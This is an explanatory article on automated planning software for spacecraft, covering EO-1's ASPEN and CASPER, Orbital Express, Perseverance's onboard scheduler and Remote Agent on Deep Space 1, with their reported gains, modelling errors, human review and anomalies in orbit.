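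Orbital Express was a much less predictable mission. In 2007 the US defence research agency DARPA flew two spacecraft to test refuelling and repair in orbit. Nobody knew exactly how long it would take to pump propellant from one to the other. Procedures could change within hours of the deadline for a plan, and one day's plan involved thousands of actions and hundreds of constraints. Knight, Chouinard and colleagues say in *Leveraging Multiple Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Improve the Responsiveness* (2014) that no number of staff could have built such a plan by hand.

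The team planned about four weeks ahead to reserve contacts, then planned again the day before. For the long-range plan, a modeller could mark a value as uncertain, such as whether clearing the pump lines would take one attempt or two. ASPEN made a separate plan for every combination of uncertain values and merged them, so the team could request enough contacts for any outcome. The merged schedules sometimes required things a single spacecraft could not do. By the day before, the team usually needed only one plan.

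The flight director estimated that ASPEN shortened the mission by 26%, halved the daily planning staff and cut planning errors by 35%. These errors were staff mistakes about which plan to run that day, not faults in the plans. Knight and colleagues estimate that ASPEN saved $10.4 million, mostly by shortening the mission, while the planning system cost less than $1 million.

### How good are the reported gains?

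People who built or used the planners supplied most of these figures, and the comparisons behind them vary a lot.

| Planner | Reported effect | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| EO-1 software, from 2004 | Over $1 million a year saved, still about 100 scenes a week | The same satellite before the software |
| ASPEN on EO-1, upgraded 2008–2009 | 217 scenes a week in tests, up from 130 | The 2004 software, given the same four weeks |
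| ASPEN on Orbital Express | 26% shorter mission, half the planning staff | The flight director's estimate of the mission without it |
| MEXAR2 on Mars Express | Half the effort of making downlink plans | The old manual method |

The Orbital Express figures are the weakest, since nobody flew the mission with manual planning and each major experiment took place only once. The 2012 comparison by Chien and colleagues also restates the effect as a 26% increase in productivity, but doing the same work in 26% less time is an increase of about 35%.

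EO-1's saving from 2004 combines the effects of the ground and onboard software. The team set out to automate the existing routine, which was the cheapest and least risky option, and did not try to take more images. The software also helped after failures, cutting recovery from a ground station problem from five days to between six and eight hours.

The later EO-1 upgrade had the best test. Chien and colleagues ran the old and new software on the same four weeks from spring 2009, excluding engineering work, and the new version scheduled 67% more scenes. They could not calculate the best possible schedule, so they dropped the temperature and manoeuvre constraints and solved the easier problem exactly. The result, 243 scenes a week, is an upper limit for the real problem, and the new software came within 11% of it. In regular use, the number of scenes rose from 91–115 a week in January 2009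 to 146–187 in September. Later accounts give smaller gains. The 2012 comparison reports 30%, and NASA's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb* reports 33% and attributes it to better temperature predictions.

The extra scenes added little scientific value by the mission's own priorities. The priority score, which counted each level as worth ten times the one below it, rose by less than 1% because the extra scenes were mostly low priority. This was partly because the operations team had learned not to request several high-priority scenes that it expected to clash, so the new software could not schedule them. The estimate that the extra scenes were worth $1.8 million a year therefore looks generous, because it values them like any others. Chien and colleagues mention this objection, but reply that more frequent images might make new kinds of study possible.

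The recorder was the tightest limit on the number of scenes. When the team removed this limit from the easier problem, the total rose from 243 to 419 a week, though the priority score did not change. The instruments would have overheated long before the total reached 419. Still, better software could not have produced most of the extra scenes without a larger recorder or more downlinks.

Planning also took less work on other missions, according to the 2012 comparison, which reports that a planner for the SOHO solar observatory cut one task from hours to seconds and that a version of ASPEN cut the planning effort for an Antarctic mapping mission to a sixth. The comparison does not explain how these savings were measured. Savings in repetitive work seem believable because they appear in reports from so many missions, but the exact figures are less reliable.

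### Errors move into the model

With a ground planner, people spend less time writing plans and more time writing the planner's model of the spacecraft and reviewing the software's plans. The model takes a long time to get right. *Using ASPEN to Automate EO-1 Activity Planning* (Sherwood, Govindjee and colleagues, 1998) describes work to encode the satellite's constraints two years before launch, yet Goddard's team planned by hand until 2004.

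On Orbital Express, modelling became daily work. Operators wrote procedures as tables in Microsoft Word, and a script converted them into ASPEN models. The script could do this because the wording was almost as strict as a programming language. When the tables did not show where a procedure branched, someone had to correct the model by hand. When the script could not find information that a command needed, it inserted a reference to something that did not exist, so that ASPEN would reject the incomplete model until a person filled the gap. These checks also exposed badly written commands in the procedures.

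A mistake in the planner's model can affect every plan until somebody notices it, whereas a mistake in a hand-written plan affects only that plan. If the model is too permissive, the planner may produce a dangerous plan and find no conflicts in it. If the model is too strict, the plans are safe but waste the spacecraft's time, and checking whether they are valid won't reveal the problem. The 2004 software for EO-1 had some needlessly strict rules. It allowed two scenes in a row only if both had the same priority, and it could replace a pair of scenes only with another pair.

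Temperature was harder to model. The Hyperion instrument warmed up while it was on and cooled slowly afterwards. The team's first model assumed that each scene added a fixed amount of heat, followed by a cooling period. This became very inaccurate when many scenes were close together. The second model also included the time since the previous scene, but the temperature of one part of the instrument depended on several days of activity. The third model simulated heating and cooling step by step. It was the most accurate but needed the most computing.

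Thousands of past scenes did not supply enough data, because the team had never taken more than two in a row with the old software and the new software would allow four. The team had to switch the instrument on and off in orbit to imitate sequences of four. A model that fits past operations well may fail when a better planner uses the spacecraft differently.

Some knowledge stays outside the software's model. ASPEN could not fully represent EO-1's pointing, so a separate program worked out the manoeuvres. That program sometimes reported that the satellite could not image target B and then C, but could image A, B and C in order. The longer sequence includes the move from B to C, so the move was possible and the program had failed to find it. The scheduler had to accept its answers anyway. MAPGEN could not represent some preferences. Scientists could require a measurement between 10:00 and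 15:00, but could not say that they would like it close to noon.

### Does human approval keep ground planning safe?

People can review every plan that ground software makes and reject the bad ones before uplink. This protects the spacecraft only if the reviewers can recognise a bad plan in the time they have.

Plans made by software can be too large for a person to check in full. A week of EO-1 scenes involved nearly 8,000 activities, and the weekly scheduler considered thousands of combinations of scenes. A person can read the list of targets and notice that an important one is missing, but can't realistically check the recorder level or instrument temperature at every moment, which software does better. The planning system for the German radar satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X generates commands fully automatically, accepts orders until six hours before uplink and can handle up to 1,000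 orders a day, or one every minute and a half. Nobody could examine each order at that rate, so meaningful approval has to apply to the system and its rules.

Time pressure also made Mars rover plans difficult to review. In early tests of MAPGEN, users found a fully automatic plan too hard to analyse before the deadline. The team therefore built plans in small pieces, so that the person who signed off on a plan had watched it being built.

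The Orbital Express team also kept its plans few enough for people to inspect. Operations staff distrusted a more compact way of handling uncertainty and wanted every possible course of events laid out. Modellers therefore marked few values as uncertain, and the largest set of plans contained 32. Knight and colleagues credit the fall in staff errors to plans that experts could easily see and inspect, and report that the team never sent a misconfigured command. This is the best evidence here for human review, though it comes from a mission that lasted less than five months.

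Overreliance is harder to judge. By 2010 EO-1's software had run for more than five years and, according to Chien and colleagues, had worked flawlessly. A reviewer who has seen that record has good reason to trust the next plan, and so less reason to check it closely. It is unknown whether EO-1's reviewers checked plans less closely as a result. The published gains are measured in scenes, hours, staff and money, and don't show how often a reviewer stopped a bad plan.

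Most planning software for space missions expands each request into the same tested steps, partly because operators discourage new sequences of commands. This makes plans easier to review, because an unusual one stands out. This familiarity helps less when the fault is in the tested steps or the numbers they rely on, because the faulty plan will look like all the others.

A second check is more useful if it does not depend on the same model as the first. EO-1's ground planner used a temperature model that also ran on the satellite to check plans during execution, so a wrong assumption about heating could have passed both checks. MAPGEN's checks were more independent because the Ames planner enforced the timing rules while the JPL editor calculated resource use with its own simulation. After the approval meeting, the team still had to turn the plan into commands and validate them before uplink.

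## What does a planner need in order to run on a spacecraft?

An onboard planner shares a slow computer with the software that keeps the spacecraft working, and nobody on Earth can review its latest plan before it takes effect. The planner needs a model small enough for that computer and a method that always finishes in time. It also needs other software to carry out the plan and stop it if necessary, and information that people on Earth prepare in advance.

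EO-1 and Perseverance met these needs differently. EO-1's CASPER used iterative repair, the same method as the ground planner ASPEN. Perseverance's software uses a simpler method. It is called Onboard Planner, but Rabideau and Benowitz (2017) point out in *Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover* that its job is scheduling. Operators send it a list of activities, and it gives them times, adds the heating and awake time they need, and leaves out any that don't fit.

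### From plan to action

A plan passes through several layers of software before anything on the spacecraft moves. The upper layers make broader decisions and work more slowly.

| Layer | What it may change | Speed on EO-1 | Speed on Perseverance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Which activities happen, in what order and when | Tens of minutes | Usually seconds, sometimes tens of seconds |
| Executive | When a planned activity starts, and whether it starts at all | Several seconds | About once a second |
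| Ordinary flight software | How the spacecraft carries out each command | Faster than the executive | Up to 64 times a second |
| Fault protection | Anything necessary for safety, including stopping the plan | Continuous monitoring | Continuous monitoring |

On EO-1, the executive, SCL, also expanded each activity into detailed commands. It sent these to the flight software in the same form as commands from the ground, so the flight software didn't have to handle them differently.

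The layers repeated some checks on purpose. An instrument left on too long would overheat, so CASPER's model paired every activity that switched an instrument on with one that switched it off soon enough. SCL timed the instrument separately and switched it off if it stayed on too long. If both failed, fault protection shut the instrument down. Chien and colleagues describe similar checks against pointing an instrument at the Sun with its cover open.

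SCL's checks were not fully independent, because the team generated the state and resource checks automatically from CASPER's model. Fault protection did not depend on that model, and EO-1's engineers reviewed every safeguard. As a precaution, the autonomy software also ran on the image recorder's processor rather than the satellite's main one.

Perseverance's planner runs on the rover's main computer, so its designers limited what it can do. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) explains that the planner cannot change when the rover communicates with Earth or an orbiter, and cannot operate a motor or camera directly. It can only start command sequences that people have written, as in earlier rover operations. To put the rover to sleep, it sends a request to the same program that handles sleep requests from the ground. That program checks that the rover won't be asleep during a communication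 window. The protections against human command errors also apply to the planner, and engineers added monitors for battery charge and for errors in the plan.

### Planning with four million instructions a second

The processor in EO-1's recorder ran about eight million instructions a second, and the autonomy software could use only about four million of them. A desktop computer of the time ran two to three billion a second, at least 500 times as many as the software could use.

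CASPER needed far more computing than the executive or the image analysis. Its code already existed and the project couldn't afford major changes to it, so the team simplified the planner's model instead. According to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, the model had only a handful of resources. Each extra resource would have added another timeline to recalculate and more possible conflicts to repair. With the small model, CASPER could build a plan in tens of minutes, and the project's ground tests required it to finish in under 30 minutes.

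The ground team still calculated EO-1's orbit and pointing. It also managed the speeds of the satellite's reaction wheels, because keeping them within limits was complicated with three wheels instead of four.

Memory was as limited as computing time. A fully detailed plan for one week, with about 100 observations and 50 contacts, would have taken about 224 megabytes of working memory, but CASPER could use only 32. It therefore kept a rough plan for the week and filled in the details only about six hours ahead, which took about 16 megabytes. It also deleted activities once they were over. Filling in the details gradually spread the computing across the week, but a conflict visible only in the details could stay hidden until a few hours beforehand.

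CASPER also corrected its predictions as the plan ran. The instruments often recorded several seconds longer than planned, which filled more of the recorder than predicted. CASPER then replaced the predicted free space on its timeline with the measured amount, and could repair any later activity that no longer fitted.

### How Perseverance builds a schedule

Perseverance's processor is about 33 times as fast as EO-1's, at 266 million instructions a second, but roughly 90 programs share it. JPL therefore split the planner into two programs. The scheduler works out the schedule, and the plan controller acts as the executive and starts the activities. The controller has a fairly high priority because it must start activities within a couple of seconds of their scheduled times. If the scheduler had the same priority, it could hold up important programs for tens of seconds.

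The 2017 prototype rebuilt the schedule at regular intervals. The version on Mars does so mainly in response to events, which saves computing time. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, lists the triggers:

- A new plan takes effect.
- The rover wakes up.
- An activity fails, or the controller stops it or refuses to start it.
- An activity ends earlier or later than scheduled by more than a set amount.
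- A timer runs out, which happens about once an hour while the rover is awake.

Together these cause about 15 scheduling runs per sol, according to *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024). Because the runs are infrequent, JPL could give the scheduler priority over the program that steers the rover around obstacles. A scheduling run during a drive may briefly delay the steering calculations, but this seldom happens.

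Each run follows the same steps, which Gaines (2022), in *The Mars 2020 On-Board Planner*, sets out in a flow chart:

1. Read the rover's current state, then put in the communication windows and the activities that are already committed.
2. Take the activity with the highest priority.
3. Start from the times at which operators allow it to begin, and remove any that would break a constraint.
4. If the activity needs warm hardware, add the heating.
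5. Remove times that the battery cannot support, and add awake time if needed.
6. Adjust any heating that overlaps with heating for another activity.
7. Place the activity, or leave it out if no permitted time remains.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 for each remaining activity.
9. If the battery would charge beyond its upper limit, add awake time to use some of the energy.

The constraints in step 3 include limits on the number of sequences that can run at once and on the amount of data, as well as pairs of activities that must not overlap. One activity can also depend on another. For example, the rover cannot take images of its new surroundings until it has finished driving.

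Once the scheduler has placed an activity, it does not move or delete it during that run. Computer scientists call this a greedy method without backtracking. It is fast, but it can miss an easy solution. Suppose the rover has to photograph a rock at any time in the morning and the moon Phobos crossing the Sun at exactly 10:00. If the rock photo has the higher priority and 10:00 is the earliest time available, the 2017 prototype would have scheduled the rock photo at 10:00 and dropped the Phobos photo, whereas a person would have moved the rock photo to 10:15 to fit both in.

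Giving Phobos the higher priority solves the problem, and people on the ground set the priorities. They also have to place each activity after the ones it depends on, or the scheduler will reject it because those aren't in the schedule yet. The next run can correct some poor choices, because it reschedules every activity that the controller has not yet committed to.

### Heating and sleep

Motors and some instruments on Perseverance must be warm before the rover can use them safely. Heating takes longer in the cold early morning than at midday, so the scheduler can't add a fixed amount of time before each activity. It treats the activity and its heating as one block whose length depends on the time of day. To limit the number of cases, it divides the sol into short intervals and assumes the temperature stays constant within each one. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) gives the interval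 length as ten minutes, though Gaines's slides use 15 as an example.

Working backwards from an activity to its heating is harder than it sounds. In this made-up example, the heating time depends on when heating begins:

| Heating starts | Heating takes | Hardware is ready |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 60 minutes | 9:00 |
| 8:30 | 45 minutes | 9:15 |
| 9:00 | 35 minutes | 9:35 |

For a drive at 9:15, the scheduler has to find when heating should start so that the hardware is ready at 9:15. It cannot subtract the heating time from 9:15, because the heating time depends on when heating starts. An early design used a root-finding routine, which generally tries a time, checks how far off the result is and tries again. The number of attempts can vary, and without a strict limit such a routine may never finish.

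JPL replaced this routine with a precomputed table. The ground already supplied tables of heating times by time of day, and the new version reverses them, so the scheduler looks up 9:15 in the last column and reads off 8:30. A lookup always finishes and takes the same amount of time. The table is less precise and relies on a temperature forecast, but the controller partly compensates by monitoring the actual temperature. It can extend the heating if the hardware is colder than predicted, or start later if it is warmer.

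Two activities close together can share their heating, which saves energy but complicates the schedule. Keeping a motor warm between them may use more or less energy than letting it cool and reheating it. The rover can sometimes sleep while it heats a device, but at other times it must stay awake. Gaines calls heating by far the most complicated part of the planner.

Sleep matters because a nuclear power source charges the battery continuously, but more slowly than the rover drains it while awake. The scheduler starts by assuming the rover's computer is off for the whole sol. It adds awake time only when an activity needs it, preferably by extending an existing awake period. The battery must never fall below a minimum charge, and operators usually also set a target charge for handover, when the next plan takes over.

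Operators mark each activity as mandatory or optional. The scheduler places optional activities last so they can't take energy or time from mandatory ones. In the 2017 design, only mandatory activities could go ahead if they would leave too little charge at handover.

### How long can a scheduling run take?

A rover needs an estimate of how long its scheduler will take, because the rest of the plan continues while the scheduler runs. JPL worked out a formula for the number of steps in a run, based on how many activities, heating periods, timelines and temperature intervals the scheduler has to consider. The formula has terms that grow with the number of activities, with its square and with its cube. The cubic term dominates for large plans, so doubling the number of activities can multiply the work by up to eight.

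The number of steps grows with the cube of the number of activities mainly because of the battery. To find a time for one activity, the scheduler tests every point at which the predicted battery charge changes. Using energy at 10:00 lowers the charge for the rest of the sol, so for each test the scheduler must recalculate the prediction from that point on. With *n* activities already scheduled, there are roughly *n* points to test and *n* values to recalculate each time, so scheduling one activity takes about *n*² steps and scheduling all of them takes about *n*³. Most other constraints take less computation, because running a command sequence at 10:00 doesn't affect how many can run at 15:00.

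Heating has a surprisingly large effect. The part of the published formula that grows with the cube simplifies to

*(8 + 128(1 + p)³) × n³*

where *p* stands for the number of heating periods. Chien's slides define *p* as the total for the whole plan, but the formula makes more sense if it is the number per activity, because each activity then adds 1 + *p* items to the timelines. On that reading, giving every activity one heating period makes this part of the calculation about 7.6 times as large.

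Although the formula counts steps rather than seconds, it was part of why the team dropped the root-finding routine, and the analysis behind it showed that every part of the scheduler must eventually finish. Chien notes that a more complicated algorithm could speed up the battery calculation, reducing *n*² to *n*. The team has instead limited *n*. Operators can send up to 100 activities, but the scheduler considers only some of them at a time and adds others as the rover completes the earlier ones. In the first year of regular use, runs took six seconds on average.

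### Acting while the schedule changes

The scheduler takes time to run. If a run takes 30 seconds, the new schedule cannot include an activity that should have started ten seconds into the run. The scheduler therefore does not change the schedule for the next stretch of time, called the commit window. The controller is responsible for activities already due to start in that window.

The commit window has a fixed length that must allow for a slow scheduler run, so the rover may wait needlessly after a quick one. JPL tried to predict the length of each run from details such as the number of activities and the length of the previous run, in order to shorten the window when possible. Bhaskaran, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) argue in *Using a Model of Scheduler Runtime to Improve the Effectiveness of Scheduling* that very cautious estimates waste opportunities because the scheduler can update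 less of the plan. JPL decided that the gain was too small to justify more flight software and testing.

The controller recovers some of the lost time without a new schedule. If the rover is idle and a later activity could start now, the controller starts it. If an activity isn't ready at its scheduled time, perhaps because a heater is still running, the controller delays it. If the delay gets too long, the controller vetoes the activity, which triggers a new scheduling run. It can also stop an activity that runs past its cutoff time.

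### A drive that ends 20 minutes early

Activities on Mars often finish early because operators plan for slow ones. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) reports that in a study of the older Curiosity rover, groups of commands finished more than 20% early on average. Curiosity's operators deliberately chose long durations so that an activity would overrun and cancel the next one in fewer than one plan in 100.

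The following example uses invented numbers. Perseverance is scheduled to drive from 11:00 to 12:30, take images for 20 minutes, and then sleep until a communication window at 15:00. The plan predicts a battery charge of 60% at handover, the required minimum. Operators have added an optional 15-minute movie of dust devils, which may start at any time from 12:00 to 14:00. The movie would use 1.7 percentage points of charge: 1.5 to keep the rover awake and 0.2 to run the camera. The original schedule leaves it out because the charge would fall to 58.3%.

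The drive finishes at 12:10 instead of 12:30. For simplicity, the example ignores the energy saved by using the motors for less time.

| | Fixed sequence | Plan that can shift times | Plan that can also add or reorder activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:10–12:30 | Awake and idle | Images | Images |
| 12:30–12:45 | Images | Asleep | Dust devil movie |
| 12:45–12:50 | Images | Asleep | Asleep |
| Charge at handover | 60.0% | 62.0% | 60.3% |

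A rover running a fixed sequence gains nothing by finishing an activity 20 minutes early, because it stays awake until the next command's set time.

The controller alone can run a plan whose activity times can shift. At 12:10 the drive has finished and the rover is idle, so the controller starts the imaging at once. The rover goes to sleep 20 minutes earlier than planned, which saves two percentage points of battery charge for later sols.

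Adding the movie requires the scheduler. The early finish triggers a new scheduler run while the rover is taking the images. The scheduler leaves the images and the communication window where they are, then tries to place the movie. The movie can start at 12:30 at the earliest, when the camera becomes free. With the movie in the schedule, the rover goes to sleep only five minutes earlier than planned, but the predicted charge at handover is 60.3%, so the movie fits.

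The scheduler could also put the movie before the images if the cameras for the images needed another 15 minutes of heating and the movie's separate camera was already warm. A controller that can only shift times might start the movie early if it were already in the schedule, but it could not add a movie that the schedule had left out.

Saving energy may be better than using it, because a fuller battery could allow a longer drive the next sol. The scheduler cannot compare that drive with a dust devil movie. It adds the movie because operators marked it as optional and enough charge remains at handover. Operators who want to save the energy have to raise the handover target or leave the movie out of the plan.

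Flexibility also helps when a drive runs 20 minutes late. In a fixed sequence, the rover might miss the images. With a flexible plan, the controller can delay them, as long as they still start within their permitted times and finish before the communication window.

### What a ground planner can do better

Software on Earth can search much longer for a good plan than software on a spacecraft can. It can move an activity, check the result and move it back, which Perseverance's scheduler never does within a run. CASPER could revise its choices on EO-1, but the slow processor allowed few attempts.

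JPL made up for some of this by doing part of the search on the ground. Before uplink, a ground tool looks for an order of priorities that will let the simple onboard method produce a good schedule. An order that suits the predicted sol may work badly if the drive fails or takes half as long as expected. Gaines and colleagues describe a prototype that simulated a plan many times with different durations, so that operators could choose priorities that worked for many possible sols.

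Neither approach makes the onboard schedule optimal. The 2017 requirements did not include finding the best schedule or fitting in the most activities, and they even allowed the scheduler to leave out a mandatory activity it could not place. Moffi and colleagues say the software is not an optimal planner, because they wanted to recover the largest amounts of wasted time and energy and were willing to leave the rest unused. This seems sensible for a rover whose fixed plans wasted so much time, but it would suit a satellite less well if its ground planner already left little time unused.

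Perseverance's scheduler depends on the ground for temperature forecasts, estimates of how long activities will take, and communication times, just as EO-1 relied on the ground for orbit predictions and station bookings. If an estimate is wrong, the scheduler may have to correct the plan repeatedly during the sol. It also cannot use the previous day's images to determine that one rock is now more interesting than another.

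In exchange, the onboard software has current measurements of the battery and temperatures and knows which activities have finished. The calculation can also be done on Earth. Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues (2021), in *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, report that ground software was already scheduling the rover's sleep and heating by March 2021. The onboard version took over more than two years later. It is useful because activities on Mars rarely take exactly as long as predicted. If they did, the ground software could produce a schedule at least as good the day before.

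## What happened when planners were first flown?

In May 1999, NASA put an onboard planner in control of a spacecraft for the first time, on Deep Space 1, a probe built to test 12 new technologies, including an ion engine. The planner was part of the Remote Agent program, which flew the probe for about 35 hours in one week. The planner on the EO-1 satellite also began as an experiment, but it went on to run the satellite for more than twelve years.

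### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL built Remote Agent from three main programs: a planner, an executive, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone. Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of the hardware to work out what had failed, then suggested a repair. A smaller program stored the mission's goals and gave the planner the ones for the next few days.

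The goals contained little detail. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists only two for the flight: spend an hour a day on navigation, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The planner worked out the rest. To navigate, the probe photographed asteroids whose positions astronomers already knew. The planner got the asteroid targets from the navigation software, scheduled the images, and added the turns needed to point the camera. When it reached a dead end, it undid its latest choice and tried another.

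Remote Agent controlled the ion engine, the camera, the navigation activities, the probe's orientation and some power switches. It could turn the probe only in ways that kept the solar panels facing the Sun. For the experiment, the team further limited it to pointing the antenna at Earth, the engine in its thrust direction, or the camera at an asteroid. The program could use up to 45% of a 20 MHz processor and a quarter of the probe's 128 megabytes of memory.

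Within those limits, Remote Agent could make a plan and carry it out without approval, and replace the plan if something failed. But a single command from the ground or from fault protection would shut it down. The team set Remote Agent to react to faults slightly sooner than fault protection did, so that it had the first chance to fix them. If it took too long, fault protection would end the experiment and deal with the fault. Operators could also bypass the planner by sending a plan made on the ground or a direct command.

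*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes the two scenarios the team originally prepared. The first was a 12-hour run to build confidence, with a plan made on the ground and the ion engine off. The second was a six-day run with onboard planning and about four days of thrust.

Neither scenario flew. In March 1999 the project's managers ruled that Remote Agent must not switch the camera off, because they worried about its temperature. They also limited thrust to about 12 hours to keep the probe on course for an asteroid encounter in July. The team therefore compressed the six-day scenario into two days and simulated a camera switch stuck in the "on" position throughout, which tested replanning and kept the camera on. Then, on 6 May, an unrelated fault put the probe into safe mode. Recovery and preparations for the encounter left only one of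 the three weeks set aside for the experiment, and the managers agreed to skip the 12-hour run. Nayak and colleagues treat that decision as strong evidence of confidence in the software, although the lack of time may explain it just as well.

The two-day scenario began on the morning of 17 May. The planner produced a correct first plan, but its search took a path that the team had never seen on the ground. The list of asteroids on the probe differed from the one on the testbed, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. Nayak and colleagues count this as a demonstration that the planner could cope with last-minute changes, though the mismatch was also a harmless mistake in preparing the flight.

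Remote Agent next tried to switch off the camera, failed, and made a new plan with the camera left on. It took the navigation images and started the engine. At about seven the next morning, the team noticed that the engine had not stopped on schedule. A timing error in the executive had blocked the plan. The probe was in no danger, and the team used direct commands to investigate before ending the run. By then the run had met about 70% of its objectives. It lasted 29 hours, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*.

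To cover the remaining objectives, the team wrote and tested a six-hour scenario in about ten hours overnight. It included thrust, three more simulated failures, and a second plan that the planner had to finish while the first was still running. The managers approved the scenario but refused to let the team install a fix for the timing error, because the fix had not had enough testing. On 21 May the second run went well until the engine was due to start. Other software on the probe failed to confirm that the engine had changed state, so Remote Agent correctly stopped the start-up. It then completed the rest of the scenario and had now met all of its objectives.

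Each objective counted in that figure was a capability that had to be demonstrated only once, such as making a plan on board, rejecting goals that would not fit, replanning after a failure, or accepting new goals from the ground. The experiment could therefore meet every objective even though one run stalled and another abandoned an engine start. The team simulated the equipment failures by feeding the software false readings consistent with a fault. The experiment is good evidence that a planner could control a real spacecraft, but 35 hours is too short to show how reliably it would do so in everyday use.

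### Earth Observing-1, one layer at a time

EO-1's team added the software in layers, so that each test depended mostly on parts that had already worked. Rabideau and colleagues describe the first five of the steps below and were still preparing the sixth when they wrote.

| Step | Reported date |
|---|---|
| The old flight software runs commands generated on the ground by the new software | July 2003 |
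| The software bridge runs on the satellite, without the planner or executive | Completed May 2003 |
| The executive runs on the satellite without the planner | Completed May 2003 |
| The planner and executive run together on simple goals | From October 2003 |
| They complete a full imaging sequence, mostly out of contact | Completed January 2004 |
| The planner changes the plan after software on board analyses an image | March or April 2004 |

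Rabideau and colleagues present the ground-generated commands as the first step, to be followed by uploading the new software, but they date the bridge and executive tests two months earlier. In JPL's flight log, too, the executive test is in May and the ground-generated commands are in July. But a test in September 2003 appears in JPL's list of faults as the first attempt to upload and test the software. The steps probably overlapped, with different versions of the software in use.

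The bridge was a small program that passed commands and status data between the old flight software and the new. The team first ran it by itself and sent simple commands through it during ground contacts. They added the executive next, again under observation. In October 2003 they added the planner, but only for goals that expanded into a few commands. On 29 October the planner and executive opened and closed the cover of the Hyperion instrument, calibrated the instrument and sent the data to Earth.

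The first attempt to take an image, on 19 November, failed. The new software left too little processor time for a task that had to run every eight seconds, and the recorder's computer restarted while recording. The satellite's main computer then switched the recorder off, which erased the new software and its logs. This was an inconvenience, but the failure would have been much worse if the planner had shared the main computer.

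The same test succeeded on 8 January 2004. A full sequence took several hours, far longer than any ground contact, so the team could not watch all of it. They first arranged to observe the part that recorded the image, and later let the satellite run the whole sequence "in the blind".

In February, the ground planner ASPEN chose between two targets using a cloud forecast from a weather satellite, and EO-1's onboard planner then carried out the choice. On 17 March, EO-1 made such a choice itself. It photographed the Great Sand Dunes in Colorado, checked the image for clouds and picked Port-au-Prince as its next target. Sherwood and colleagues date the first runs of this kind to April, but JPL's log lists the March test as a success.

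The team had to upload every possible follow-up scene before the onboard software analysed the first image, so the software could only choose from a few prepared options. Scientists wanted to give it broader instructions, such as photographing a flooded river on the next five passes, or until the water receded. But a two-week prediction of the satellite's position could be off by a couple of seconds, and a scene lasted only eight seconds. The extra scenes could also clash with downlinks that people had booked without knowing whether there would be a flood.

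### Twenty successes

The validation agreement required EO-1's software to demonstrate four capabilities five times each:

- planning and taking an image
- sending image data to Earth
- keeping or discarding data after analysing its content
- choosing the next target after analysing an image

The software achieved the twentieth success on 14 May 2004, and JPL declared it fully validated. The 20 successes came from 11 tests, because one test could count toward two capabilities. The five tests in January, for example, each counted as both an image and a downlink.

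Failed tests did not count against the total. From the first attempt at an image to the end of validation, JPL's log contains 16 tests that involved imaging, and three of them failed outright. On 1 April, a timing bug made the executive report that a step had failed when it had actually succeeded, so the image analysis never ran. Six days later a routine ground command restarted the recorder's computer and put the new software out of action for several days. In a fourth test, on 25 March, the image was completely cloudy and the software could not choose a new target from it. (JPL's summary table wrongly lists this as one of the five successful retargeting runs, but the log contains five others.)

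The tests also carried less risk than the list of capabilities might suggest. When the team first tested whether the software could discard a cloudy image, they replaced the deletion with a dummy command. The spacecraft still sent the image to the ground, so people could check whether the software had been right.

The software's later record is a better argument for it. By August 2005 it had planned about 2,700 more images and chosen new targets about 300 more times. JPL gives two dates for when the software became the satellite's primary operations system, November 2004 and January 2005, perhaps because it began running around the clock only in January. According to NASA, it ran EO-1 until 2017, took more than 67,000 images and issued about three million commands. It controlled every activity except manoeuvres and orbit burns.

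Most of those images began with a request from Earth. *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy*, by Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, reports that by early 2006 the software had taken more than 4,000 images since its validation. Onboard analysis had triggered follow-up observations in just over 400 cases. More than 700 EO-1 observations had been prompted by a separate network, in which other satellites and instruments on the ground detected fires, floods and eruptions, and ASPEN scheduled EO-1 to look at them. The ground route was therefore used more often than the onboard route, even on the satellite built to demonstrate onboard decisions. The onboard planner still had to fit each new request from the ground into its current plan.

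### What went wrong in orbit

JPL counted about 25 anomalies in the 22 months up to July 2005. Four of them caused scenes to be lost. Many of the others were minor, and they were more frequent after each new software release.

The most common cause of anomalies was a wrong model of the spacecraft in the planner or the executive. EO-1 had no accurate testbed with real instruments, a transmitter or a recorder, so the team wrote simulators, but some of their assumptions were wrong. If the model and the simulator contained the same mistake, the test would pass. JPL describes 14 of the anomalies in detail and labels six of them software errors, five modelling errors and three operator errors, so the ranking of modelling errors as the most common cause must rest partly on anomalies it does not describe.

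One such mistake caused a downlink to fail on 14 July 2004. The executive's model required the transmitter's voltage and current to be at the correct level before the transmitter was switched on, but those readings were meaningless until it was on. The ground simulator had no transmitter and always reported the "on" values, so the rule had never caused a problem. In orbit, the executive did not start the downlink. It also did not erase the images, because the model allowed that only after a successful downlink. Operators sent the data down manually, and no images were lost.

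Another model did not account for people intervening. In January 2005, operators switched the transmitter on for an unscheduled contact. The planner's model allowed the transmitter to go from off to on, but not from on to on. Because the transmitter was already on, the model ruled out the next scheduled contact, and the planner deleted it. The operators soon switched the transmitter off again, but the planner treated it as too late to restore the contact. The team removed the rule, which had never been needed for safety.

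The worst anomaly that JPL describes came in February 2005. While trying to separate two overlapping scenes, the planner left the satellite in an unusual state that its model had no way to leave. Every later scene conflicted with that state, so the planner kept deleting scenes. The satellite lost 11 before operators noticed that no images were arriving and stopped the software. A correction followed, but in June another pair of overlapping scenes left the instrument covers open, and the planner began deleting scenes again. This time the executive closed the covers before the satellite turned, and the planner could resume.

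In these cases, the wrong model made the software refuse valid commands or remove valid activities, and the satellite lost observations or contacts but was not damaged. In August 2004, the executive instead sent a command too early, and the recorder stopped a couple of seconds before the instruments did. The executive had a rule against this, but it had not yet received the instruments' status when it sent the command. The team moved the command later in the sequence.

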